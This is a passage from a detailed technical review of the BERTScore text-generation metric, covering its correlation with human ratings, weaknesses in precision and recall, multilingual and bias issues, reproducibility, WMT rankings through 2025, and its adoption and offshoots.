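The captioning test used 12 entries to the 2015 COCO Captioning Challenge, in which systems described photographs that had about five human captions each. People had judged how often a system's captions were at least as good as a human's, and how often they were indistinguishable from a human's. The text-compression test used shortened versions of texts, which people had rated for grammar and for how well they kept the original meaning. These are the Pearson correlations with human judgment, with METEOR for comparison:

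| Human judgment | Precision | Recall | F1 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions: at least as good as a human's | −0.105 | 0.888 | 0.322 | 0.606 |
| Captions: indistinguishable from a human's | −0.041 | 0.863 | 0.350 | 0.594 |
| Compression: meaning | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Compression: grammar | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Compression: average of the two | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.36 |

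On captions, F1 did worse than METEOR, a metric from 2005, while recall did far better. Precision is probably a poor guide because vague captions score well on it. If the reference is "a brown dog leaps for a red frisbee in the park", every word in the candidate "a dog in the park" has a good match, but the caption leaves out most of the scene. A more detailed caption may lose precision by mentioning a true detail that the reference omits. Since raw F1 is nearly the average of precision and recall, differences in precision unrelated to quality can obscure the useful information in recall.

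With only twelve systems, these correlations are uncertain. The standard 95% confidence interval is 0.64 to 0.97 for recall's correlation of 0.888, and −0.31 to 0.76 for F1's correlation of 0.322. Recall was clearly useful here, but F1 may have been anything from useless to fairly good.

In the compression results, recall tracked meaning, while precision tracked grammar better. This is consistent with how the two scores work. Recall falls when the candidate leaves out something in the reference, and precision falls when the candidate contains something that matches nothing in the reference, as is often the case with garbled words. F1 had the highest correlation with the average of both ratings.

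Combining precision and recall into F1 can cause problems when scoring summaries. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took 100 news articles that each had an original summary and ten more by other people. They used the original summary, typically three sentences long, as the candidate and the other ten as references. They then cut more and more tokens off the end of the candidate. A shortened summary contains less information and may stop mid-sentence, so a sound metric should score it lower.

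Recall fell as the cuts grew, but precision rose enough to cancel the loss, so F1 didn't fall. He and colleagues suggest that different people's summaries of an article overlap most at the beginning. Cutting the end would then remove the tokens with the weakest matches and raise the average for the rest. This is a conjecture, but it fits the way news articles put the main facts first. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L also failed this test.

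All the metrics passed when He and colleagues repeated the test on single-sentence translations from WMT. The candidate and the reference usually differed by only a few tokens there, so every part of the candidate had a close match and cutting any of it raised precision little or not at all. This may be why tests on translations didn't reveal a problem with F1 in summaries.

He and colleagues advise reporting precision, recall and F1 together, or giving recall more weight within F. The usual formula for weighting recall is

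$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,PR}{\beta^2P+R}$$

where $\beta=1$ gives ordinary F1 and larger values favour recall. Suppose that cutting a summary raises precision from 0.90 to 0.93 and lowers recall from 0.88 to 0.86. F1 rises from 0.890 to 0.894, so the damaged summary scores higher. With $\beta=2$, the score falls from 0.884 to 0.873.

Recall on its own has the opposite weakness because it doesn't penalize extra text. He et al. list it among the scores that fail when the candidate is a copy of the source text. A copied article contains nearly everything in a summary of it, so almost every token of the reference has a good match. Recall is therefore safest when the candidates have similar lengths, as captions do. For summaries, it is best to report recall alongside precision or the average candidate length.

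### Long texts and multiple references

With BERT and RoBERTa, BERTScore ignores everything after the first 510 tokens, so a system could end every long report with nonsense without lowering its score. According to the software's documentation, BERTScore is "undefined" for texts beyond this limit, although the program still returns a number. Lightning AI's version also trims long texts, but users can change its length limit, so two people using the same model may score different portions of a text.

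For longer inputs, the documentation suggests XLNet, and the software also supports Longformer and BigBird, two models designed for long documents. Scores from these models aren't comparable with scores from RoBERTa. BERTScore's developers chose the recommended layers using translated sentences, so there is little reason to assume that those layers are best for a ten-page report.

Only the best-scoring reference counts, so adding a reference can raise the result but never lower it. A caption that scores 0.90, 0.91 and 0.94 against three references gets 0.94, but it would get 0.90 if only the first reference were used. Systems scored with five references therefore tend to look better than equally good systems scored with one. Taking the best score suits captions because people can describe a picture in many ways, and a good caption needs to match only one of them.

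### Languages other than English

Multilingual BERT covers 104 languages, but Zhang and colleagues warn that its scores are less stable for languages with few resources. Katzy and colleagues' study shows that the default models can be unreliable, at least for program comments. Human labellers judged 64% of the English comments correct and only 12% of the Chinese ones, yet the Chinese comments' BERTScores were only slightly lower. This comparison alone is weak evidence, because the English and Chinese scores came from different models with different typical ranges.

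The researchers also found heavy overlap between the scores of correct, partially correct and incorrect comments. They then replaced the comments with random tokens, drawn either from a language model's vocabulary or from the surrounding program. In all five languages, the BERTScore values for this noise overlapped with those for real comments, whereas BLEU and ROUGE scored most of it near zero. Program comments are hard to score because they mix prose with the names of variables and functions, and the default models had no special training on code, so the result may not apply to news or conversation.

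With the larger set of encoders, 1.4% of the English comments whose BERTScore fell in the "correct" band were actually incorrect, compared with 23.3% of the Greek ones. Part of this gap arises because more of the Greek comments were incorrect overall (45%, compared with 8% in English). Selecting by BERTScore cut the share of incorrect comments to about a sixth of its original level in English, but only to about half in Greek. Both figures probably make BERTScore look slightly better than it is, because the researchers set the bands using the same comments.

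In languages with many word endings, words more often split into several tokens. With MoverScore, Chen and colleagues compared keeping all of a word's tokens, keeping only the first, and averaging them. The choice hardly changed the correlation with human ratings for most languages, but it had a considerably larger effect for Turkish and Russian. BERTScore keeps all the tokens by default, and anyone who changes this should report it.

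### Social bias

A language model's social stereotypes also affect the score. *BERTScore is Unfair* (2022) tests this with pairs of candidates that differ only in a word for a social group, each scored against a neutral reference. One reference is "The CEO helped the nurse because the nurse needed help". The candidates replace the second "the nurse" with "she" or "he". Nothing in the reference indicates the nurse's gender, so both should score the same. With scores rescaled so that the lowest in the test set is 0 and the highest is 100, BERTScore gave the candidate with "she" 72.5 and the one with "he" 53.4.

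The cause seems to lie in the matching. In a similar example with MoverScore, "she" matched "nurse", while "he" matched only "the". The researchers measured bias as the average gap between the two candidates in a pair, whichever scored higher. They covered gender, race, religion, physical appearance, age and socioeconomic status:

| Metric | Language model | Gap for gender | Average gap, all six |
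|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | none | 0.10 | 1.16 |
| METEOR | none | 1.08 | 3.81 |
| BERTScore | RoBERTa-large | 6.99 | 6.30 |
| BERTScore | RoBERTa-base | 3.75 | 5.13 |
| BERTScore | BERT-large | 4.39 | 5.35 |
| BERTScore | BERT-base | 8.73 | 5.98 |
| BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings | BERT-large | 27.08 | 14.15 |

For gender, the researchers also calculated an average that counts gaps against the stereotype as negative. It was 4.43 for BERTScore with RoBERTa-large, so the stereotyped sentence scored higher on average. These gaps are percentages of the score range within each test set. Because all the candidates are close to their references, that range is probably narrow and the gaps in raw BERTScore small. They could still change the ranking of two nearly tied systems. The risk is greatest when a system has to choose a pronoun, for example when translating from Turkish, which uses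 the same word for "he" and "she".

Changing the model can reduce the bias with little effect on how well scores correlate with human ratings. BERT-large has half the gender gap of BERT-base, and both had an average correlation of 0.796 with human ratings on WMT's 2020 translations. An existing version of BERT-large, trained on Wikipedia text with gendered words swapped, cut the gap from 4.39 to 2.09, with a correlation of 0.794. Small add-on layers, trained to give both sentences in a pair the same score, reduced the gap for BERT-base from 8.73 to 4.21. The researchers tested these remedies only for gender, and a model with less bias on one attribute may have more on another. BERT-large, for instance, has a larger gap than BERT-base for religion.

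### What a paper has to state

A reader can learn very little from "BERTScore: 0.91" without knowing the settings used. The original software therefore prints a line of text, which its developers call a hash code, next to each result. With the default English settings, the code begins `roberta-large_L17_no-idf`, which gives the model, the layer and the absence of idf weights. It then gives the versions of the software and of the Hugging Face transformers library that runs the model. The code ends in "-rescaled" if the user asked for rescaling. On the example files in the documentation, F1 is 0.759 with rescaling and 0.959 without it.

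The library version matters because updates can change scores. According to the release notes on PyUp, one update to the library changed a default in RoBERTa's tokenizer, which had previously put a space before each text. RoBERTa treats a word as a different token when a space precedes it. The change lowered the correlation with human ratings, although BERTScore's formula stayed the same. The developers restored the old behaviour and told users to install version 0.2.2 to reproduce the paper's RoBERTa results. They later added an optional faster tokenizer and warned that it also changes scores. Default models can change too. The developers added the Turkish BERT model in version 0.3.10, so Turkish scores from earlier versions probably came from multilingual BERT.

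This record-keeping seems to have made BERTScore's results easier to reproduce. When Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce the published results of four metrics, BERTScore was the only one without notable problems. They got an average correlation of 0.354 on WMT's 2018 translations into English, compared with 0.353 in the original paper, and no language differed by more than about 0.003. They say MoverScore and BaryScore were harder to reproduce partly because they lacked hash codes. MoverScore's developers had also prepared the text differently for two languages without mentioning it in the paper or the code. For the fourth metric, SentSim, the published correlations had been calculated with the wrong column of a data file, which didn't contain human ratings.

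Other implementations of BERTScore make the hash code easier to miss. Lightning AI's returns it only if the user asks. Hugging Face's requires either a language or a model name, and if the user gives only a language, it uses the default model for that language. Writing "we used the Hugging Face implementation" in a paper therefore doesn't tell readers which model was used.

The hash code also leaves out several things that affect the score:

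| Information | In the hash code? |
|---|---|
| Language model and layer | Yes |
| Idf weights on or off | Yes |
| Versions of the software and the transformers library | Yes |
| Rescaling | Yes |
| Precision, recall or F1 | No |
| Number of references for each candidate | No |
| How many texts exceeded the length limit, and what happened to them | No |
| Source of the idf weights, if not the test set's own references | No |
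| Changes to the text before scoring, such as removing stopwords | No |

A paper on summarization could cover all of this in two sentences: "We report BERTScore precision, recall and F1 against one reference per article, without changing the text. The hash code is `roberta-large_L17_no-idf_version=0.3.12(hug_trans=4.17.0)`, and the software truncated 14 of the 500 candidates at 510 tokens." Another group could then score its own system on the same articles and compare the results.

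## How well it agrees with human judges

The original case for BERTScore rests mainly on WMT's 2018 metrics task, whose systems translated between English and seven other languages, in both directions. Zhang and colleagues compared BERTScore with the metrics that other teams had entered, including RUSE, a trained metric fitted to human ratings from earlier years. These are the correlations with human ratings for translation into English, Kendall for single translations and Pearson for whole systems:

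| Source language | Systems | Single texts: BLEU | Single texts: RUSE | Single texts: BERTScore F1 | Systems: BLEU | Systems: BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 5 | 0.233 | 0.347 | 0.404 | 0.970 | 0.990 |
| German | 16 | 0.415 | 0.498 | 0.550 | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Estonian | 14 | 0.285 | 0.368 | 0.397 | 0.986 | 0.990 |
| Finnish | 9 | 0.154 | 0.273 | 0.296 | 0.973 | 0.998 |
| Russian | 8 | 0.228 | 0.311 | 0.353 | 0.979 | 0.990 |
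| Turkish | 5 | 0.145 | 0.259 | 0.292 | 0.657 | 0.499 |
| Chinese | 14 | 0.178 | 0.218 | 0.264 | 0.978 | 0.988 |

BERTScore's clearest advantage is on single texts. It correlated better with human ratings than BLEU in all 14 directions, and better than RUSE in all seven directions that RUSE covered, without being trained on such ratings. Its Kendall correlation of 0.550 means that, ignoring ties, BERTScore and the raters put 77.5% of pairs in the same order, against 71% for BLEU. For Czech the shares are 70% and 62%. For Chinese, BERTScore's share is only 63%, compared with 50% by chance.

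At system level, BERTScore had little room to improve on BLEU, which already had a correlation of 0.947 or more with human scores in every translation direction except the two involving Turkish. Excluding Turkish to English, BERTScore's gains were mostly between 0.002 and 0.03. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that a few outlying systems can also produce false confidence in a metric. If four systems have human scores of 70, 71, 72 and 73 and metric scores of 0.63, 0.62, 0.61 and 0.60, the metric ranks them in reverse order and the correlation is −1. Adding one terrible system with a human score of 40 and a metric score of 0.40 raises the correlation to 0.98.

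Turkish to English is the exception in the table, but BERTScore's correlation of 0.499 there comes from only five systems, so the usual 95% confidence interval runs from −0.69 to 0.96. BERTScore's components also differed widely on these systems, with 0.791 for precision and 0.054 for recall. On Zhang and colleagues' 10,000 artificial mixtures of the systems, F1 overtook BLEU, by 0.760 to 0.586. Both results depend on the same five systems' output, so they are equally weak evidence, the first against BERTScore and the second for it.

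### Picking the best system

Developers usually need to decide which of several versions to keep, and a correlation over all systems doesn't directly show which one is best. Zhang and colleagues therefore drew 100 of the artificial systems at random, checked whether the system the metric scored highest was also the one the raters scored highest, and repeated this 100,000 times. Random guessing would succeed 1% of the time.

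| Direction | Correlation over the artificial systems, BERTScore F1 | Best system found: BLEU | Best system found: BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 0.998 | 80.3% | 82.4% |
| English to German | 0.988 | 61.0% | 70.3% |
| Czech to English | 0.978 | 13.4% | 17.5% |
| English to Finnish | 0.969 | 8.8% | 8.2% |
| English to Turkish | 0.910 | 2.9% | 3.1% |

BERTScore did better than BLEU in 13 of the 14 translation directions, often by a small margin. But a high correlation with human judgments doesn't guarantee that a metric will pick the best system. For Czech to English, BERTScore had a correlation of 0.978 and still chose the wrong system more than four times out of five. These errors may be minor, since mixtures of the same translations tend to have similar quality and the second-best system may be nearly as good as the best. A higher rate was possible for English to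 Turkish, where YiSi-1 found the best system 39.8% of the time and the precision version of BERTScore found it 37.2% of the time.

### Paraphrases with swapped words

Zhang and colleagues also tested BERTScore on PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words and were made largely by swapping words. For example, "Flights from New York to Florida" becomes "Flights from Florida to New York". A good metric should score this pair lower than a true paraphrase. For comparison, they used ordinary pairs of questions from the website Quora, some of which were duplicates.

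The measure of success is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-paraphrase pair. Random scoring would give 0.5.

| Metric | Ordinary question pairs | Word-swapped pairs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.707 | 0.527 | −0.180 |
| METEOR | 0.755 | 0.532 | −0.223 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.740 | 0.536 | −0.204 |
| EED (character edits) | 0.743 | 0.611 | −0.132 |
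| CharacTER (character edits) | 0.698 | 0.650 | −0.048 |
| chrF++ (shared character and word sequences) | 0.577 | 0.608 | +0.031 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.761 | 0.685 | −0.076 |

BERTScore's advantage over chance shrank from 0.261 to 0.185, a loss of 29%, so the paper's phrase "drops only slightly" understates the change. BLEU lost 87% of its advantage, so BERTScore is far more robust than word overlap, and it had the highest score of any untrained metric on the swapped pairs. But CharacTER lost less, and chrF++ lost nothing, although its advantage was small to begin with. An area of 0.685 also means that a false paraphrase outscores a true one in nearly a third of comparisons.

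BERT itself can do better on this task when trained for it. A BERT classifier trained on ordinary Quora pairs scored 0.351 on the swapped ones, worse than guessing, because it had learned to treat shared words as a sign of shared meaning. After training that included swapped pairs, it scored 0.831. Matching tokens by cosine similarity recovers only part of this ability to detect the change of meaning.

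### Comparison with trained metrics

BERTScore soon lost its lead to trained metrics. BLEURT and COMET, both from 2020, learn to predict human ratings from the candidate and the reference, and COMET also uses the source text.

The largest comparison of these metrics comes from Microsoft. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, collected 2.3 million ratings of single sentences from 4,380 systems. The raters were paid bilingual speakers who compared each translation with its source and never saw the reference. This matters because a rater who has read the reference may favour translations worded like it, which would flatter every metric that uses one. Kocmi and colleagues then asked how often a metric and the raters agreed on which of two systems was better:

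| Metric | All pairs (3,344) | Significant human difference (1,717) | Significant, but not overwhelmingly so (541) | Parliamentary discussions (78) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 83.4% | 96.5% | 90.6% | 93.6% |
| BLEURT | 80.0% | 93.8% | 84.1% | 89.7% |
| BERTScore | 78.3% | 92.2% | 81.0% | 71.8% |
| chrF | 75.6% | 89.5% | 75.0% | 57.7% |
| BLEU | 74.6% | 88.2% | 74.3% | 61.5% |

BERTScore came sixth of 12 metrics. The first column understates every metric's accuracy, because the raters had no significant preference in about half the pairs. In the second column, BERTScore chose the wrong system about 134 times, COMET 60 times and BLEU 203 times. The third column leaves out the easiest cases, where the difference in human scores was significant at the 0.001 level, and in the remaining cases BERTScore was wrong twice as often as COMET. The last column suggests that its accuracy also drops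 more from news to transcribed speech, though 78 pairs is a small sample.

Kocmi and colleagues recommended COMET as the main metric. They recommended chrF, which compares character sequences, as a secondary metric and for languages COMET doesn't support. They advised against using BLEU at all. They list BERTScore as running on multilingual BERT, so using RoBERTa-large instead might have narrowed the gap for translations into English.

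Chen and Eger (2022), in *MENLI*, found the same order on WMT data from several years between 2015 and 2021. These are their average Pearson correlations:

| Metric | Trained on human ratings? | Single texts | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | Yes | 0.708 | 0.807 |
| COMET | Yes | 0.676 | 0.808 |
| BERTScore | No | 0.620 | 0.799 |
| MoverScore | No | 0.567 | 0.806 |
| ROUGE | No | 0.425 | 0.774 |
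| BLEU | No | 0.380 | 0.757 |

BERTScore was the best untrained metric on single texts. In comparisons between systems, the top four metrics differ by less than 0.01. The trained metrics' lead on single texts may be somewhat inflated, because they are trained on old WMT ratings, which also make up half of this comparison. A later version of BLEURT, for instance, was trained on the ratings from 2015 to 2019. If the version Chen and Eger tested was too, its training data included some of the test data. Kocmi and colleagues' result is less likely to have this problem, since Microsoft collected its own ratings.

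### Summaries

There is less evidence for summaries, and "agreement with humans" can mean several things. Two collections of human ratings are commonly used. SummEval (Fabbri et al., 2021) contains ratings of news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. RealSumm (Bhandari et al., 2020) contains ratings of how much of the reference's content a summary includes.

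Chen and Eger tested BERTScore and several similar metrics on RealSumm and SummEval. On RealSumm, most of the standard metrics had system-level Pearson correlations with human judgments of only 0.5 to 0.7, while two metrics that Chen and Eger built from entailment models were above 0.8. On SummEval, the entailment metrics agreed much better than the other metrics with human ratings of consistency, which fall when a summary states something the article doesn't support.

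A high correlation with RealSumm's human ratings would not show that BERTScore detects false statements. Those ratings reward coverage, so a summary that includes every fact in the reference and adds a false one can still get full marks. SummEval has four separate ratings, and a single score cannot track all of them when they disagree, as they do for a fluent summary with an invented detail. Anyone who cites BERTScore's agreement with human judgment on summaries should specify which human rating they mean.

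### The WMT rankings of 2024 and 2025

*Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) ranked BERTScore 18th of 26 metrics. Its average agreement with expert raters was 0.617, between BLEU's 0.589 and COMET's 0.688. The top metric, a combination of other metrics, had 0.725, and a large language model prompted to grade translations (an LLM judge) came fifth with 0.711.

BERTScore contributed little on some of the tasks, which the average doesn't show. The organisers included a control that uses only the source text, so it gives every translation of a sentence the same score and in effect calls every comparison a tie. Its agreement with the raters is above zero because they also had ties.

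| Task | Source-only control | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET | Best metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, systems | 0.406 | 0.736 | 0.749 | 0.879 | 0.905 |
| English to German, single texts | 0.429 | 0.431 | 0.435 | 0.482 | 0.542 |
| English to Spanish, systems | 0.580 | 0.512 | 0.587 | 0.778 | 0.838 |
| English to Spanish, single texts | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.682 | 0.683 | 0.689 |
| Japanese to Chinese, systems | 0.546 | 0.740 | 0.799 | 0.813 | 0.911 |
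| Japanese to Chinese, single texts | 0.435 | 0.435 | 0.451 | 0.496 | 0.561 |

On single texts, BERTScore beat the control by at most 0.016, while the best metrics beat it by more than 0.11 for German and Chinese. The Spanish translations were hard for every metric to tell apart because raters found almost nothing wrong with most of them. BERTScore could still compare whole systems in German and Chinese, but by 2024 it was poor at identifying the better of two good translations of the same passage.

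The 2025 results look like a comeback. Lavie and colleagues tested 14 language pairs with references and ran BERTScore on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. The column on the right leaves out translation systems whose developers may have tuned them to score well on automatic metrics:

| Metric | Single texts | Systems | Systems, without tuned ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | 0.558 | 0.791 | 0.789 |
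| chrF | 0.554 | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BERTScore | 0.553 | 0.770 | 0.764 |
| TASER-Ref, a judge built on OpenAI's o3 | 0.549 | 0.846 | 0.840 |
| BLEU | 0.543 | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| COMET | 0.539 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25, a trained metric | 0.530 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.489 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| Claude 4 as judge | 0.352 | 0.833 | 0.834 |

On single texts, BERTScore ranked ahead of COMET and every general-purpose LLM judge. BLEU, which dates from 2002, also beat COMET and was only 0.010 behind BERTScore, so the ranking doesn't show that BERTScore had become a better metric. The organisers called the result surprising and asked for further analysis. They pointed to harder source texts, longer passages, fewer passages per language, and a wider range of languages and quality.

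BERTScore's system-level lead over COMET is partly due to tuning. When developers tune a translation system to score well on COMET, COMET overrates its output. With such systems excluded, COMET's agreement with human judges rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and BERTScore's fell to 0.764, which erased BERTScore's lead. Few developers tune for BERTScore because it is out of fashion, and it would lose this advantage if they started.

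The LLM judges' weak results on single texts are probably partly due to coarse scoring. A judge that gives most translations 85 or 90 produces many ties, while most of the 2025 raters used a slider with 101 positions. The judges also worked without references, from one simple prompt, and GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 are now old models. *North Small Translate* (2026), which presents a translation model from Cohere, interprets the 2025 results to mean that trained metrics no longer follow human ratings well and that strong language models excel, and it uses GPT-5.6 Sol as its judge. The 2025 results support that interpretation for comparing whole systems, which is what a paper of this kind needs, but not for comparing single texts.

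BERTScore is also unusually dependent on good references. Lavie and colleagues compared languages where raters ranked the human reference above every machine translation with languages where they ranked it in the middle. BERTScore's system-level agreement with human judges was 0.148 lower in the second group, while COMET's was 0.043 lower and GPT-4.1's was 0.030 lower. This dependence is likely to matter more as machine translations improve, because BERTScore can penalize a translation for differing from a worse reference.

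WMT changed its segment-level measure again in 2026. According to *Hy-MT3* (2026), the measure is now a correlation of score differences between pairs, over eight priority directions. Its results can't be compared with the figures above.

#### How large a difference means something

Lavie and colleagues also worked out how far apart two systems' scores must be for the difference to be significant. For BERTScore, a gap of 0.0029 gave 80% confidence that the difference was statistically significant on the metric itself. The gap had to be 0.014, nearly five times as large, for 80% confidence that human raters would see a significant difference. The corresponding gaps for BLEU, on its scale of 0 to 100, are 0.87 and 3.0.

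A BERTScore improvement of 0.005 can therefore be statistically significant even when there is little reason to think that people would notice it. The thresholds apply to the XLM-RoBERTa version used in that evaluation, and other models will have different ones. They do not replace a significance test, or human evaluation when the decision matters.

### Why a good correlation can hide serious errors

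Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, point out that correlations give little information about when and why a metric departs from human judgment. The arithmetic shows how much can go missing. Suppose a metric has a correlation of $r$ with human ratings on ordinary texts, and the ratings have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Now suppose that a share $p$ of the texts contains a serious error, such as a reversed meaning, for which raters take off $D$ points and the metric takes off nothing. If these errors are unrelated to the text's other qualities, the new correlation is

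$$r'=r\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+p(1-p)D^2}}$$

Take a correlation of 0.60, a standard deviation of 20 points, and an error in one text out of 100 that costs 50 points. Then

$$r'=0.60\cdot\frac{20}{\sqrt{400+0.0099\cdot 2500}}\approx 0.58$$

The metric missed every serious error in the test set, and its correlation with human judgments fell by 0.02. In Chen and Eger's comparison, BERTScore was 0.056 behind COMET and 0.240 ahead of BLEU, so a loss of this size would hardly affect a ranking.

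Comparing whole systems hides the errors even more. If an error lowers the score by 50 points in 1% of texts, the system's average falls by only half a point. If all the systems make the error equally often, their order doesn't change. Worse systems also tend to make more errors of every kind, so a metric can rank them correctly by their clumsy wording even if it detects no reversed meanings. Ranking by wording probably worked better in 2018 than now, when the best systems write fluently and differ mainly in occasional mistakes.

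A metric can also be good at detecting errors but agree less closely with human ratings. Chen and Eger's entailment metrics were much better than BERTScore at detecting errors that the researchers had inserted into translations, but their correlation with human ratings of ordinary single translations was only about 0.45, compared with 0.620 for BERTScore. A standard correlation mostly measures how well a metric tracks average quality, which is different from how well it detects serious errors.

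Lavie and colleagues tested the second more directly by looking for translations that a rater had scored below 10 out of 100. Many were in the wrong language, dialect or script. For each metric, the organisers chose the cutoff that best separated these failures from the rest, and computed F1 from its right and wrong alarms. A second human rater provided a comparison:

| English into | Second rater | Claude 4 | BERTScore | Source-only control |
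|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 77% | 84% | 76% |
| Serbian | 86% | 73% | 50% | 8% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 61% | 51% | 18% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 49% | 36% | 26% |
| Estonian | 24% | 19% | 16% | 14% |
| Russian | 13% | 16% | 10% | 13% |

BERTScore did fairly well by the standards of automatic metrics, and for Arabic it beat Claude. But for Serbian and Bhojpuri it was far worse than the second rater at identifying failures that a reader of the language would notice at once. For Estonian and Russian, even the two raters seldom agreed on which translations had failed, so those rows can't show much about any metric. All these figures are favourable to BERTScore because they use the best cutoff, which nobody would know in advance.

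Entrants in WMT's 2026 error-detection task mark each error in a translation and label it minor or major. A missed major error counts four times as much as a missed minor one. As baselines, the organisers plan to use xCOMET, a trained metric that marks errors, and four general-purpose language models, but not BERTScore. BERTScore usually gives one score for a whole text, which doesn't show where the errors are.

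## How it became a standard metric

Trained metrics overtook BERTScore in translation soon after its publication, but most of its citations came later, and it spread mainly to other kinds of text. Zhang and colleagues created BERTScore's public code repository on 20 April 2019, posted the preprint the next day, and presented the paper in 2020 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

By March 2023, the paper had more than 1,700 citations, according to Chen and Eger. They called BERTScore the most popular metric at the time, presumably among those built on language models, since BLEU and ROUGE were more common. An undated page on UPDF AI, a site for reading papers, lists 6,383 citations. If the two counts are comparable, more than 70% of the citations came after March 2023. Paper Digest's *Certificate of Recognition* (2026) ranks it the second most influential paper from ICLR 2020,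 based on citations in research papers and patents.

Accuracy alone can't explain this success. MoverScore came out within months of BERTScore, and the two agree with human ratings about equally well when they use the same language model. Yet *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood et al., 2024) reports 40 uses of BERTScore and six of MoverScore in the 2023 papers it surveyed. BERTScore's head start and ease of use probably explain the gap.

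### Why it was easy to adopt

BERTScore needs only a candidate and a reference. A trained metric also needs human ratings for training, which Zhang and colleagues considered costly to collect for each new dataset. They also warned that such a metric might work poorly on subjects missing from its training data. METEOR needs no ratings, but it relies on stemmers and synonym dictionaries, which limited its full set of features to five languages. BERTScore could use multilingual BERT, which covered 104 languages.

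Running it takes one Python function or one command. The software's documentation gives this example for English:

`bert-score -r example/refs.txt -c example/hyps.txt --lang en`

The two files contain the references and the candidates, one per line.

By about the end of 2020, Hugging Face had added BERTScore to its datasets library, which many researchers already used, so they didn't need to install a new package. Lightning AI later included it in TorchMetrics, and de Langen wrote the version for SpeechBrain. Benchmarks also adopted it. Sebastian Gehrmann and colleagues included it in *The GEM Benchmark* (2021), a collection of text-generation tasks with a shared set of metrics.

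BERTScore probably also caught on because its main result is an F1 score, which machine-learning researchers know from classification. There, an F1 of 0.93 usually means that a system makes few mistakes. A raw BERTScore of 0.93 doesn't mean this, because random pairs of English sentences already score about 0.83 with the default model. *RECOM* (2026), a study of answers to questions on Reddit, warns that an F1 of 85% doesn't mean the answer is 85% similar to the reference, and recommends reporting the score for random pairs next to the result.

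### An addition to BLEU and ROUGE

Schmidtová and colleagues read 110 papers from two conferences and found that 102 of the papers evaluated a text-generation system. Three other surveys cover different literature. For *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), Yang, Feldhus and colleagues used language models to extract the metrics from 14,171 papers from four conferences between 2020 and 2025, and people checked samples of the results. *References Matter* (2025) covers recent papers on summarization, and *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (2025) reviews 113 medical studies.

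| Survey | What it counts | ROUGE | BERTScore | BERTScore for every 100 of ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidtová and colleagues | Uses of a metric | 92 | 40 | 43 |
| Yang and colleagues | Papers | 1,838 | 886 | 48 |
| *References Matter* | Share of summarization papers | 79% | 44% | 56 |
| *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* | Studies | 74 | 20 | 27 |

BLEU was more common than ROUGE in the first two surveys, with 95 uses in the first and 2,384 papers in the second. The counts in the first row are probably higher than the number of papers, because a paper that reports both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L can count twice.

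BERTScore hasn't replaced the older metrics. In the summarization papers, the shares using ROUGE and BERTScore add up to 123%, so at least 23% of the papers reported both. That is more than half of the papers that used BERTScore, and the true overlap is probably larger. Yang and colleagues likewise found that researchers usually report metrics like BERTScore alongside BLEU and ROUGE. Reporting more than one metric is an improvement on earlier practice. *A global analysis of metrics used for measuring performance* (2022) found that, in a collection of benchmark results, BLEU was the only metric reported in 80.2% of the cases where it appeared.

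Old metrics remain useful for comparing new results with earlier ones. If an earlier paper reported only ROUGE and didn't release its system's summaries, nobody can calculate their BERTScore now, so a new paper has to report ROUGE to make the comparison.

In translation, COMET rather than BERTScore reduced BLEU's dominance. BLEU's share of translation papers fell from 88.6% in 2020 to 61.8% in 2025, according to Yang and colleagues. COMET has been the second most common metric since 2022, and 39% of translation papers used it in 2025. ROUGE and BERTScore dominate in summarization, so BERTScore became a standard metric in a field where there was much less evidence for it than in translation.

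### Offshoots and use as a training reward

Other researchers kept BERTScore's matching step, which still requires a reference, but changed what it matches. *CodeBERTScore* (2023), by Shuyan Zhou and colleagues, compares computer programs using a language model further trained on code. The model also takes the plain-language instruction for the program as input, but only the code tokens count towards the score. *SpeechBERTScore* (2024), by Takaaki Saeki and colleagues, compares recordings. It uses vectors for short slices of audio, so the two recordings can differ in length. *ViLBERTScore* (2020), by Hwanhee Lee and colleagues, compares image captions using a model that takes the picture as input when computing the vectors for both captions. The vector for "bat" can then depend on whether the photo shows an animal or a baseball game.

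BERTScore can also serve as a training signal. In 2019, Siyao Li and colleagues used it to train a summarizer by reinforcement learning. The model generates a summary, which is scored against the reference with BERTScore, and training makes high-scoring summaries more likely. The researchers wanted to reward good paraphrases, which ROUGE penalizes.

In *BERTTune* (2021), Inigo Jauregi Unanue and colleagues trained translation models on BERTScore more directly. The usual way to improve a neural network is to calculate how a small change in each of its internal numbers would affect the score. This breaks down when the model picks a word, because a small change either leaves the word the same or replaces it with another. They avoided the problem by giving BERTScore a blend of words at each position. If the model assigns the probability $p(w)$ to each word $w$, and $\mathbf{e}(w)$ is the vector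 that represents the word at the scoring model's input, the blend is

$$\bar{\mathbf{e}}=\sum_w p(w)\,\mathbf{e}(w)$$

The blend changes smoothly with the probabilities, so the effect of a small change on the score can be calculated.

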